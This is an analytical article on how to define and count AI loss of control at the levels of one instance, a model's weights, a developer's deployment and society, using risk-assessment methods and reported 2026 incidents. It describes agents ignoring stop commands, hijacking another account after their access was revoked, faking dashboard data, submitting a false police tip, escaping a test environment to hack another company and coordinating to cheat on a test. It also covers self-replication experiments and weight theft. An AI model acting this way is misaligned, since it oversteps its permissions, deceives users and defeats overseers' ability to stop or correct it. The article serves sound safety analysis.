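# Scope levels for AI loss of control: one instance, a model's weights, a developer, society

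## What can be lost when control of an AI system is lost

In writing on artificial intelligence, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The term now appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which both place duties on developers to assess the risk. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they differ on how capable the system has to be and whether humans could ever regain control. Usage in older industries did not settle the meaning. In aviation the term can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, and in cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal records.

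Stix and colleagues sort cases by how much harm an event does (severity) and how hard it is to interrupt (persistence). Cases also differ in what has escaped control, which could be one running instance of a model, the weights from which all instances start, everything a developer runs, or a system that nobody anywhere can switch off. Authors usually settle this through their wording, without arguing for it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two influential definitions. The EU Code's concerns the ability to direct, modify or shut down "a model", while the International AI Safety Report's requires systems to be outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. An event could easily meet the EU definition and fall far short of the other.

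The scope level of a loss-of-control claim identifies what has escaped control. Authors usually mean one of four levels: the instance, the weights, the deployment or society. No published standard uses exactly these four, so readers often have to infer the level from what an author defines or counts.

### From one file to many running copies

Training a language model produces a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns input into output. To use the model, an operator loads a copy of the weights into the memory of a server's processors. A large provider does this on many servers at once, and each server works on many tasks in parallel. An instance is one running copy of the model working on one task or session, with its own tools and its own context (the instructions, files and results it has received so far). Instances of the same model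 share their weights but not their contexts. Closing one instance does not change the file or any other instance.

Weights on their own can only produce output. Software around the model reads that output, carries out any commands in it and feeds the results back, and this loop makes the model an agent. Stix and colleagues therefore count other components as part of an AI system, including databases that it searches and certain kinds of prompts. They also distinguish affordances, the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world, from permissions, the authorisations to use them. For example, access to a company's code is an affordance, and a rule that a person must approve each change before it takes effect limits the permission to use that access.

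The developer may run instances for its own staff and for paying customers, and it may license cloud companies to do the same. A deployment is all the instances, infrastructure, permissions and oversight through which a developer runs its models. Some developers also publish their models' weights, and then anyone with suitable hardware can start instances with whatever tools and permissions they like. A developer can cut off a customer's account, but it can't delete published weights from the computers of people who have downloaded them.

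### Four questions that separate the levels

Safety engineers have a general account of control that helps distinguish the levels. Barrett and colleagues take it from STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a method long used in safety-critical industries. A controller acts on a process through actuators and learns the state of the process through sensors. Accidents happen when the controller can no longer keep the process within safe bounds. On this account, a claim that someone has lost control is incomplete unless it names the process, the controller and the action that no longer works. Calculating a rate of control loss also requires choosing a unit to count.

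| Level | What is under control? | Who controls it? | What would stop it? | Losses per what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | One running copy on one task | The user or operator of the session | Ending the process or revoking its access | Session |
| Weights | The model's file and all copies of it | The developer and any licensed holders | Deleting or securing every copy | Model-year |
| Deployment | All the instances a developer runs, with their infrastructure and oversight | The developer | Halting the service, withdrawing permissions, restoring earlier versions | Developer-year |
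| Society | The system wherever it runs | Companies and governments together | Joint action against its hardware, power and networks | Calendar year for the whole world |

A definition of loss of control can specify who loses control without specifying what they lose control of. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines it from the developer's perspective, as occurring when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. The "system" could be a single session or a model with a million sessions open.

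In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. Their levels are levels of goals, with minor goals serving larger ones, and do not match the rows of the table. The point still applies to the table, since a user can lose control of a session while the developer keeps full control of the servers.

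The boundary between a developer and society also matters because the same event is a different kind of loss for each. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a coding agent inside a generic AI company and sets the system boundary at the edge of the company. If someone steals the company's model, the company loses intellectual property, while society may face the uncontrolled spread of the technology. Carlucci and colleagues treat society as a separate, higher-level stakeholder because they think an analysis of both at once would be too diffuse to produce usable requirements.

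### One coding agent at each level

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent and also uses it in-house. The agent reads code, writes changes, runs tests and can start jobs on the company's servers. Over a year, the developer and its customers open 20 million sessions.

An engineer notices that one session of an AI agent is deleting test files and presses stop. The agent has already started a background job that keeps deleting files for forty minutes, until an administrator kills it. The engineer has lost control of one instance, but every other session responds normally.

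In a worse case, a copy of the weights reaches a server that the developer does not own. A thief may have taken it, or an agent with access to the company's storage may have sent it. The developer can still end any session on its own machines, but not on the other server. The administrator ended the runaway job in the engineer's session by killing it, but whoever holds the copied weights can start new instances for as long as they keep the file and pay for hardware.

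A developer can also lose control of its deployment. By now its agents write much of the code for the company's monitoring and access systems. Staff discover that some changes have switched off logging. They cannot tell which sessions made the changes, and they cannot undo them without breaking the tools they need for the repair. When they end one session, others restart its work. This fits Carlucci and colleagues' definition of loss of control inside a company, in which people can no longer "reliably constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" what the agents change in time to prevent serious harm. Under this definition, a shutdown that works a week too late still counts as a loss. Outsiders can still act, since the company's cloud provider can disconnect it and a government can order the power off.

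At the level of society, cloud companies, network operators and governments cannot stop the system even by working together. Its instances run in many countries, on hardware whose owners depend on them or do not know they are there, and new instances replace the ones that authorities shut down.

These cases grow steadily worse, but an accident can reach a later one without passing through the earlier ones. A human thief can take the weights without any session misbehaving. A developer can also lose control of its agents as a whole while each session obeys every stop command, because the agents make more changes than the staff can review. Barrett and colleagues similarly observe that control systems in general can reach a hazardous state even when each AI operates exactly as its developers trained it to.

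### The vocabulary of risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the risk of accidents that are too rare to count. Analysts trace chains of events from an initial fault to its possible outcomes and estimate how likely each chain is. The method came to prominence in the Apollo space programme and then spread to nuclear power and other industries, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it for reactors, and its *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) illustrates the method with a parachute jump. The chain starts with the jump and can end in three ways: the main parachute opens and the jumper lands safely, the main fails but the reserve opens and the jumper survives, or both fail and the jumper dies.

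A chain's end state is the outcome at which analysts choose to stop following events. Choosing a scope level largely means choosing an end state. For example, a study of the coding agent could end at "a session continued after a stop command" or continue to "a copy of the weights is on an outside server".

A frequency is the expected number of occurrences per unit of time. In the glossary, it is distinct from a probability, which has no unit and cannot exceed one. If the developer runs 20 million sessions a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 probability of continuing after a stop command, the frequency is 2,000 such sessions a year.

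Exposure is the amount of activity by which analysts divide the number of events to get a rate: sessions, model-years, developer-years. (In nuclear regulation the same word means contact with radiation.) A rate says little without it. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, shows this for a single run, in which an agent makes repeated attempts at a task up to a fixed limit K. On each attempt there is a probability *e* that the agent acts outside its approved scope, which Bouke calls escape, and a total probability *h* that the run ends in any way, escape included. If both stay constant, the probability of escape within K attempts is

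F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

If each attempt has a 1% chance of escape and a 1% chance of proper completion, and the run can't end any other way, the chance of escape is 9% over ten attempts and 32% over fifty. The risk grows with the number of attempts even though the agent's behaviour on each one stays the same.

An escape rate per run does not determine the rate per model, even when the number of runs is known. If N runs are independent and each has a probability F of escape, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − F)^N. With F at 1 in 10,000 and N at 10,000, that is 63%. But Bouke warns that runs may not be independent, because a shared environment, a common task difficulty or a common model can make them fail together. The chance of at least one escape could then be anywhere from F to the smaller of N × F and 1, which in this example is 0.01% to 100%.

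A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened. A surrogate metric is the frequency of an earlier event that is easier to measure, which analysts use in place of the frequency of the final harm. The best-known surrogate is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage a reactor's core.

Core damage can occur without harming the public. The NRC's glossary defines it as the onset of damage serious enough that, if not stopped, radioactive material could leave the core and affect public health. The fuel need not have melted. For the public to be harmed, material must also escape the containment building around the reactor. The consequences then depend on external factors, which NRC material on the later stages of an assessment lists as including the weather, the size of the population and its evacuation. Core damage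 can therefore be estimated from the plant's design and operation alone, without the later steps needed to estimate deaths.

The NRC's main goals concern deaths among the public, and limiting core damage frequency serves them indirectly. In 1990 the Commission endorsed a benchmark of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). For one class of new designs, it also accepted a conditional probability of 0.1 that containment fails once the core is damaged. Multiplying the two figures gives 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for an accident in which the core is damaged and containment fails. NRC staff meanwhile tried to define an event closer to the harm, a "large release" of radioactivity. They gave up in 1993 because any definition, combined with the proposed limit of one in a million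 per reactor-year, would have been far stricter than the health goals.

Ferrante (2026), of the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, however, asks those who use a surrogate to show how it connects to the higher safety objectives and to re-examine the assumptions behind that connection. For reactors, the chance of containment failure provides part of the connection, but loss of control has no counterpart yet. Carlucci and colleagues point out that there is no established way to break a path to catastrophe into quantified steps, and no past catastrophe to check the numbers against. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that people assessing AI use coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, when data are this scarce.

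### Thousands of losses a year, or none

Suppose that over a year, 2,000 of the coding agent's sessions kept running after a stop command. No copy of the weights got out, the staff could always halt the whole service, and no government had to step in. An analyst would count 2,000 losses of control at the level of instances and none at the level of the weights, the developer or society. The underlying frequency at those three levels may not be zero, but a year without events leaves the analyst very little data to estimate it from.

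Published work measures AI loss of control in different ways. Bouke found 22 public reports, dated between January 2025 and September 2026, of agents that acted or tried to act outside the scope their operators had approved. Carlucci and colleagues reported in June 2026 that no catastrophic loss of control had yet occurred. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores each model instead of counting events. The score combines misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and evasion of monitoring, and ranges from 0.06 to 0.17 for the models covered. These results can all be correct. The dispute is over which measure of the risk a developer or regulator should use, and what each would oblige them to do.

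## The case for counting single running instances

Losses of control over single instances are common enough that counting them can reveal a change in their frequency, which is useful even if each loss does little harm. If escapes of a model's weights became five times as frequent, going from one every fifty years to one every ten, the chance of a year without an escape would fall only from 98% to 90%, so an analyst would learn almost nothing from such a year. The same fivefold increase in misbehaving sessions, from two a day to ten, would be obvious within weeks.

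Investigators can also examine a single session closely. The transcript shows the agent's instructions and where it departed from them, and a developer can rerun the session with one detail changed. Anthropic did this after its model Claude Mythos 5 acted against real systems during a cybersecurity exercise that it had been led to treat as a simulation. Researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model still took offensive actions, so its mistake about the setting can't be the whole explanation.

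Small failures may also give early warning of large ones. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) compare them to near misses in aviation, which airlines report to find weaknesses before a crash. Their evidence is mostly transcripts of single sessions, so they work at the level of the instance without arguing for it.

### What the Loss of Control Observatory counts

Shaffer Shane and colleagues work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation. Since February 2026 the Centre has run a Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Observatory looks for scheming, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour that is only covert or only misaligned. It draws on posts on X (formerly Twitter) in which users share a screenshot of an AI system's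 output or a link to a conversation.

Keyword searches returned 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, discarded the clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420. The paper's abstract calls these "transcripts", though most were rejected at the next step. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each post with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. To score 5, a post had to include a transcript or screenshot better explained by scheming-related behaviour than by ordinary error. Only 895 posts, fewer than one in 200, scored 5 or more. Merging reports of the same event and removing experiments left 698 incidents.

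To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. They agreed with each other at 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus slightly better, at 0.77. But the researchers had chosen the 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour they were looking for. Qualifying posts are much rarer in the real stream, so if the model wrongly passed just one post in 500, those mistakes would make up about 370 of the 895.

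The incidents vary widely. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop. Another lost its access to the chat service Discord when its operator revoked it, then took over a different agent's account and kept posting. A coding agent invented data to make a broken dashboard look fixed. In the only incident to score 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and published a blog post shaming the maintainer after he or she rejected it. No incident scored 9, and 516 of the 698 scored 5, the lowest passing mark.

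Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse. Exceptions included a coding agent that deleted a company's live infrastructure, including two and a half years of student submissions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents.

They found that the number of incidents grew rapidly. To test whether people were simply posting more about AI, they compared this growth with two broader measures over the same months.

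| Measure | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

Incidents grew much faster than either kind of discussion, so a general rise in complaints about AI can't account for the whole increase.

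Later counts are harder to interpret. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the exact counts as 158 in June, 306 in July and 1,664 for the year so far. But the Observatory had already counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, or 10.0 a day, compared with 9.9 a day in July. June also seems to have been a quiet month. The rest of the year accounts for 1,200 incidents, which is 240 a month if the total stops at the end of July and about 200 if it runs to the Observatory's announcement on 28 August. Part of July's increase was therefore a return to the earlier level. July could still be a record if the Observatory has since changed its method or revised its older figures.

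Even so, the Observatory picks up events that other collections miss. The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories, added 148 incidents of all kinds from May through July 2026. Journalists have little reason to report that an agent ignored a programmer's instructions if nobody was hurt.

### What single cases have revealed

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known one. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained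 no description of a suspect.

The incident can easily be traced to a gap in the model's instructions. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out using forms in general. The police say the tip, dated 18 July, went to spam and never reached investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The public learned of it twelve weeks after it happened. A working stop button was no help while the people who could have pressed it didn't know anything had happened.

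Other actions in the disclosure were more deliberate. Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data that the owners offered only for a fee. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) notes that some of the behaviour occurred in Anthropic's internal use of the models and not only in tests. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. These several cases exposed gaps in the instructions and the monitoring, but they do not show how often sessions go wrong in this way.

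A more serious case came to light in July 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected and contained an AI agent that had compromised part of its infrastructure. OpenAI (2026) then announced that its own models had driven the attack. It had been running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a benchmark, after weakening their tendency to refuse hacking tasks. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, the models found a previously unknown software flaw in OpenAI's testing environment and used it to reach the internet. Fox Business' *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test* reported that the two companies believed this might be the first publicly disclosed case of a model breaking into another company's systems on its own during a controlled evaluation.

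OpenAI had started the test, but the victim detected and contained the agent. This matters for assessing control, and a count of incidents would leave it out. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done on both companies' networks. It also began working with METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. According to Monaco Life's *OpenAI admits its own AI models hacked a rival company*, Hugging Face's own investigators gave the attack's code and commands to commercial AI models for analysis, but the models refused to process them because their safety filters could not distinguish evidence of an attack from an attack.

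### Why a rising count need not mean a rising risk

The number of incidents that an observer records is roughly

count = N × p × q,

where N is the number of sessions, p is the chance that a session goes wrong in the relevant way, and q is the chance that a failure ends up in the count. For the Observatory, q requires a user to notice the failure and post it on X with evidence, and the screening to pick it up. Only p describes how the models behave. If people ran two and a half times as many agent sessions and became twice as likely to post about failures, the count would rise fivefold with no change in p.

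Comparing incidents with general discussion of AI removes only part of this problem. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, and several new coding models were released during the five months the study covered. People who had used chatbots began giving agents access to their files and accounts. A screenshot of an agent deleting a folder is more convincing than one of a chatbot giving a strange answer, so the number of credible incidents could easily grow faster than the number of complaints. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use of agents or changes in reporting might explain the rise. They also think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, partly because many professional developers cannot share transcripts from work.

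The count is least reliable for deception, the behaviour that matters most, because a user can report a lie only after discovering it. If models became better at deceiving people, q would fall, and the number of reported incidents could drop while the danger grew.

Reports also come in waves, as they did in the summer of 2026. The day after OpenAI's announcement, the security company Xbow described a similar incident of its own, in which an agent broke into a system and stole credentials during a lab test. The incident had happened seven months earlier, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, having reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A chart of disclosures by date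 would therefore show a sudden rise in July, even though some of the incidents were older. An expert interviewed by Scientific American suspected that other companies had been less forthcoming.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from the press. It listed the Observatory's July total as a separate incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Anyone who combined the two collections would count the July incidents once individually and again as a news story. The trend in the OECD monitor also depends on the measure used, since incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

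Developers could do better, since they know how many sessions they run. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* proposes that they search their records for scheming and report it as a fraction of the runs they examined. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for cases in which models had reached the open internet and found four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is one in 120 million, but this rate is a poor measure of how a model behaves when it has the opportunity. All four cases occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet, so they should be compared with the number of runs that had such a connection. The four also did not include the false police tip, which came from a different kind of test.

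Even a perfect denominator would not solve the problem of pooling unlike events. The Observatory's total gives the invented dashboard data the same weight as the agent that got around the loss of its Discord access. Its scores do not fully separate them either, since they mainly rate how strong and credible the evidence is. A total can hide a rise in serious events, as it did in US aviation in 2025. Runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without clearance, fell slightly overall, but the most serious ones rose by 44% (Ryan, 2026, *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*). The Observatory's researchers say that a growing proportion of incidents show more severe deception. If that holds up, it is better evidence of rising risk than July's total.

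It can also be unclear what counts as one event. In September 2026 Reuters documented thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Within hours volunteers were finding more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). This could be one incident or thousands. Each session on its own might show little more than an agent reading and editing a web page, and the worrying part is what the sessions did together. Anthropic's four cases were easier to count because each involved a single instance that made no attempt to coordinate with others.

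### Whether to call these events loss of control

To many readers, "loss of control" suggests a system that nobody can stop. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe catastrophic loss of control in similar terms, and they call their own 698 cases "scheming-related incidents". By August, the headlines were about record numbers of "loss of control incidents", a reading that the Observatory's name encourages. The objection is that people who hear of 300 losses of control in a month, and see almost no lasting damage, may pay less attention to a warning about something much worse.

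The Observatory measures apparent scheming, which only partly overlaps with loss of control. Many of the incidents are not losses of control over an instance, since a user whose chatbot has lied about its work can usually close the session. The Observatory also leaves out events that would qualify as loss of control, because it tells its scoring model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. For example, the engineer's runaway deletion job should score below 5 if a plain software bug caused it.

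Another version of the objection is that the instructions are to blame. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, describes tests in which one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. Schneier read the full prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes without breaking any rules, like a genie that grants a wish too literally. The false police tip fits this description well, since nothing in the instructions prohibited it.

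Loopholes do not explain every case. In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute that began on 25 July, the prompt specified which networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. The Institute still found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. Even when an agent does exploit a loophole, the operator has failed to constrain it. The loophole affects whether the model should be called deceptive, but has much less bearing on whether anyone was in control of it.

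Defenders of counting can reply that these events are useful as precursors, if they are labeled as such. A precursor is an event that completed part of a path to the outcome of concern but stopped short of it. Anthropic makes a related argument for studying individual failures, which is that once developers can point to an agent that altered records or hid a code change, they can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. Some classifications already separate such events from the worst outcomes. Stix and colleagues call the mildest cases "deviation". In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 of its own loss-of-control scale.

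The reply is convincing only for events that can be shown to lie on a path to a wider loss of control. The agents that reached Hugging Face got out of a test environment and into another company's systems, two steps that a model would probably also need to take to copy its weights elsewhere. The coding agent that faked its dashboard data took neither step. Its behavior may still reveal a tendency to deceive, but that is a weaker kind of evidence, and a count that combines the two has no clear meaning.

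METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* comes closer to what the reply requires. It covers 44 incidents and scores each one separately for how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived people. The catalogue doesn't show how often such incidents happen, because METR chose 18 of them as the most interesting cases from its own evaluations, in which it had found more than 100 instances of cheating. It is more useful for comparing incidents with a specific outcome, a rogue deployment, in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Some incidents came close to the severity needed to set up a minimal rogue deployment, but keeping one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down appeared to be well beyond the agents' demonstrated abilities.

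## The case for counting a model's weights

A developer can shut down a rogue deployment on its own servers, but not a copy of the weights on a machine elsewhere. Whoever has that copy can run it again next week or in five years, and can pass it on. Closing a session solves the problem permanently only if the weights stay secure, which is the main argument for measuring loss of control at the level of the weights.

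A copy of the weights also lacks most of the developer's safeguards, because request filters, logs, permissions and account bans are part of the deployment. The file includes only the safeguards that training produced, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has the file can remove those with further training.

Another reason to count a model's weights is that all its instances share them, so a tendency that appears in one session may be present in the rest. Suppose training has left the coding agent with a habit of switching off logging whenever logging slows a job down. An engineer who notices can close that session, but the agent may do the same in any of the year's other 20 million sessions. To remove the fault, the developer has to retrain the model or withdraw it. Aviation regulators follow similar reasoning when they ground every aircraft of one type after finding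 a design flaw in a few.

### One escaped copy, or no copy under control

"The developer does not control all copies of its weights" can mean that at least one copy is outside the developer's control, or that every copy is. A thief who copies the coding agent's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer can still update the agent, restrict it or switch it off for every customer. The developer would lose control of every copy only if it also could not stop its own machines, and by then it would have lost control of its whole deployment.

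The two events also differ greatly in likelihood. Suppose ten data centres each hold a copy of the weights, and each copy has a 1% chance per year of leaving the developer's control. If the centres fail independently, the chance that at least one copy leaves the developer's control in a given year is 9.6%, and the chance that all ten do is 1 in 100 billion billion. If a single fault could affect all ten centres, the two figures would be much closer.

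Existing definitions leave unclear whether loss of control means the escape of a single copy or a wider failure. Under the EU Code's wording, a developer that can shut down its own copies but not a stolen one has either kept or lost control, depending on what "a model" covers. The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as nobody having control, which may exclude theft altogether, since the thief may fully control the stolen copy. The escape of a single copy is the more useful event to count, because it can happen while everything else the developer runs works normally.

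### Four ways for weights to leave

| Route | Has an instance misbehaved? | Who controls the new copy? | Can the developer recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | No | The thieves | Only copies that the authorities can find and seize |
| Theft by insiders | No | The insider or a buyer | As above, though the list of suspects is shorter |
| Deliberate publication | No | Everyone who downloads the file | No |
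| Copying by the model itself | Yes, unless a person ordered it | Possibly nobody | Only by finding and clearing every machine that holds a copy |

Once a copy of a model's weights has left the developer's control, the developer can never be certain of recalling them. Even if police seize a thief's computer, the developer cannot prove that the thief made no second copy.

Theft and publication can happen without any instance doing anything wrong, so a count of escaped weights largely measures a company's security and its business decisions. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers a company could withstand. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart explains that level 1 holds off amateurs, level 3 holds off criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is for a company that a state has made a priority target. Thiergart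 estimated that most leading developers had just about finished level 2 and were moving towards level 3. The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly level 3. Neither estimate gives much reason to think these companies could keep out a determined state.

The routes can overlap. An insider could order an agent to copy the file, and an agent that obeyed would be under the insider's control throughout. Investigators who found the copy on an outside server might not know at first whether a person or a model had put it there.

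Models can also seriously misbehave without their weights being moved. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called the July attack by OpenAI's models "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI could cut off the models by stopping the test as long as the weights remained on its servers, but it could not have cut off an escaped copy that way.

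### When the developer publishes the weights

Publication is the hardest route to classify, because published weights can't be recalled and yet nothing has gone wrong. On 6 October 2026 the French company Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). It planned to publish the weights on 27 October, after about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). By 29 October they were available on Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). At one byte per parameter, the file would be about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

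Companies describe such releases as a transfer of control to the user. In its announcement, Mistral promised customers "the power to own, customize, and control their AI". When Amazon (2026) published the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December, it reported that customers think open weights "put them in control of their AI". In ordinary usage, people who deliberately hand something over have not lost it. Counting publication as loss of control would also add many product launches to the record. Mistral Large 4 and Ergo would count as two losses of control in five weeks, though neither case involved misbehaviour.

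However, a developer decides to release a model's weights based on what it knows at the time. If somebody discovers six months later that a little retraining gives the model a dangerous ability, the developer might want to withdraw it but would be unable to. Even when the developer acts on purpose, publishing the weights also removes a means of stopping the model that other people might have relied on, since a government can no longer halt its use by ordering the developer to switch it off.

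Some definitions would count every published model if read literally. Uuk and colleagues' definition would, because developers can't steer copies that strangers run. But their study covers only cases in which an AI system resists or circumvents oversight without any human intending it, so it excludes planned releases. It makes most sense to record publication separately, as the point after which the developer has given up control and can't recall the model. If someone running a downloaded copy later loses control of it, that should count as a new event.

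Users can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are published. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests on average, but this figure describes the weights as released. Further training can change a model quickly. In the three weeks between the preview and the release, Mistral's own additional training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 28% to 41%. Users can retrain their copies too, so one name may soon cover many models with different abilities and faults. An analyst calculating a rate per model-year then has to decide which copies still count as the same model.

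Open weights also make it harder for developers to observe incidents, as Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. Records of misbehaviour may therefore be least complete for the models that nobody can withdraw.

Publishing weights matters more as open models improve. Ergo solved 65% of Amazon's own software engineering tasks, compared with 85% for the closed model Claude Opus 5.5. But it beat the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 (55%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (41%). If that pattern continues, abilities that someone would have to steal weights to get this year will be free to download one model generation later.

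### Whether a model could copy itself out

Self-copying by the model is the only route that depends on an AI system's own behaviour, and the evidence about it has changed quickly. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, which is a model's ability to create and maintain copies of itself. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the right thing and covered all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They judged the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability.

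The review rated replication only "speculative" because it had just two studies to draw on, and they disagreed. Pan and colleagues tested a small number of integrated scenarios and found evidence of the ability. Black and colleagues tested many of the component tasks separately and found that models fell short. Neither study showed a model sustaining copies of itself without human help against realistic obstacles, such as having to acquire computing power and avoid detection. The review came out in October 2026 but covers systems only up to mid-2025.

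Newer models do much better. In a May 2026 paper for the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues tested whether an agent could break into a vulnerable machine and start a working copy of a model there, along with the software that makes the model an agent. Among the closed models, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and GPT-5 in none. Both date from 2025, roughly when the review by Uuk and colleagues ends. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 81% and 33%. A successful copy could then repeat the process against another machine.

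In this experiment, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 copied the weights of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. To copy its own weights, a closed model would first have to get past its developer's security. The experiment didn't test this, so the results do not show that Claude can steal its own weights from Anthropic. Qwen models did copy themselves, and one with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33% of attempts. The experiment measured whether agents could replicate, not whether they would do so without being asked.

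A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) provided evidence about keeping copies running. It describes a worm (malicious software that spreads by copying itself between machines) that ran on an open model small enough for a single graphics processor. The researchers, mostly at the University of Toronto, released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common security weaknesses. Over seven days, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. It drew its computing power from the machines it had taken over, so it did not depend on any single machine, and no company could have stopped it by cutting off access to a model.

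The worm shows both why control of the weights is valuable and why counting losses of it can mislead. If the worm had depended on a closed model, the provider could have blocked its account. But the model's developer had already published the weights, so if a criminal released a similar worm, it would add nothing to a count of escaped weights, however far it spread. The model also didn't defy anyone, since people designed the worm to spread and launched it. No one has tested whether a model would escape from a well-defended developer on its own initiative and then survive. Uuk and colleagues suspect that fully realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties may be impossible to get, because responsible researchers will not run the test under real conditions.

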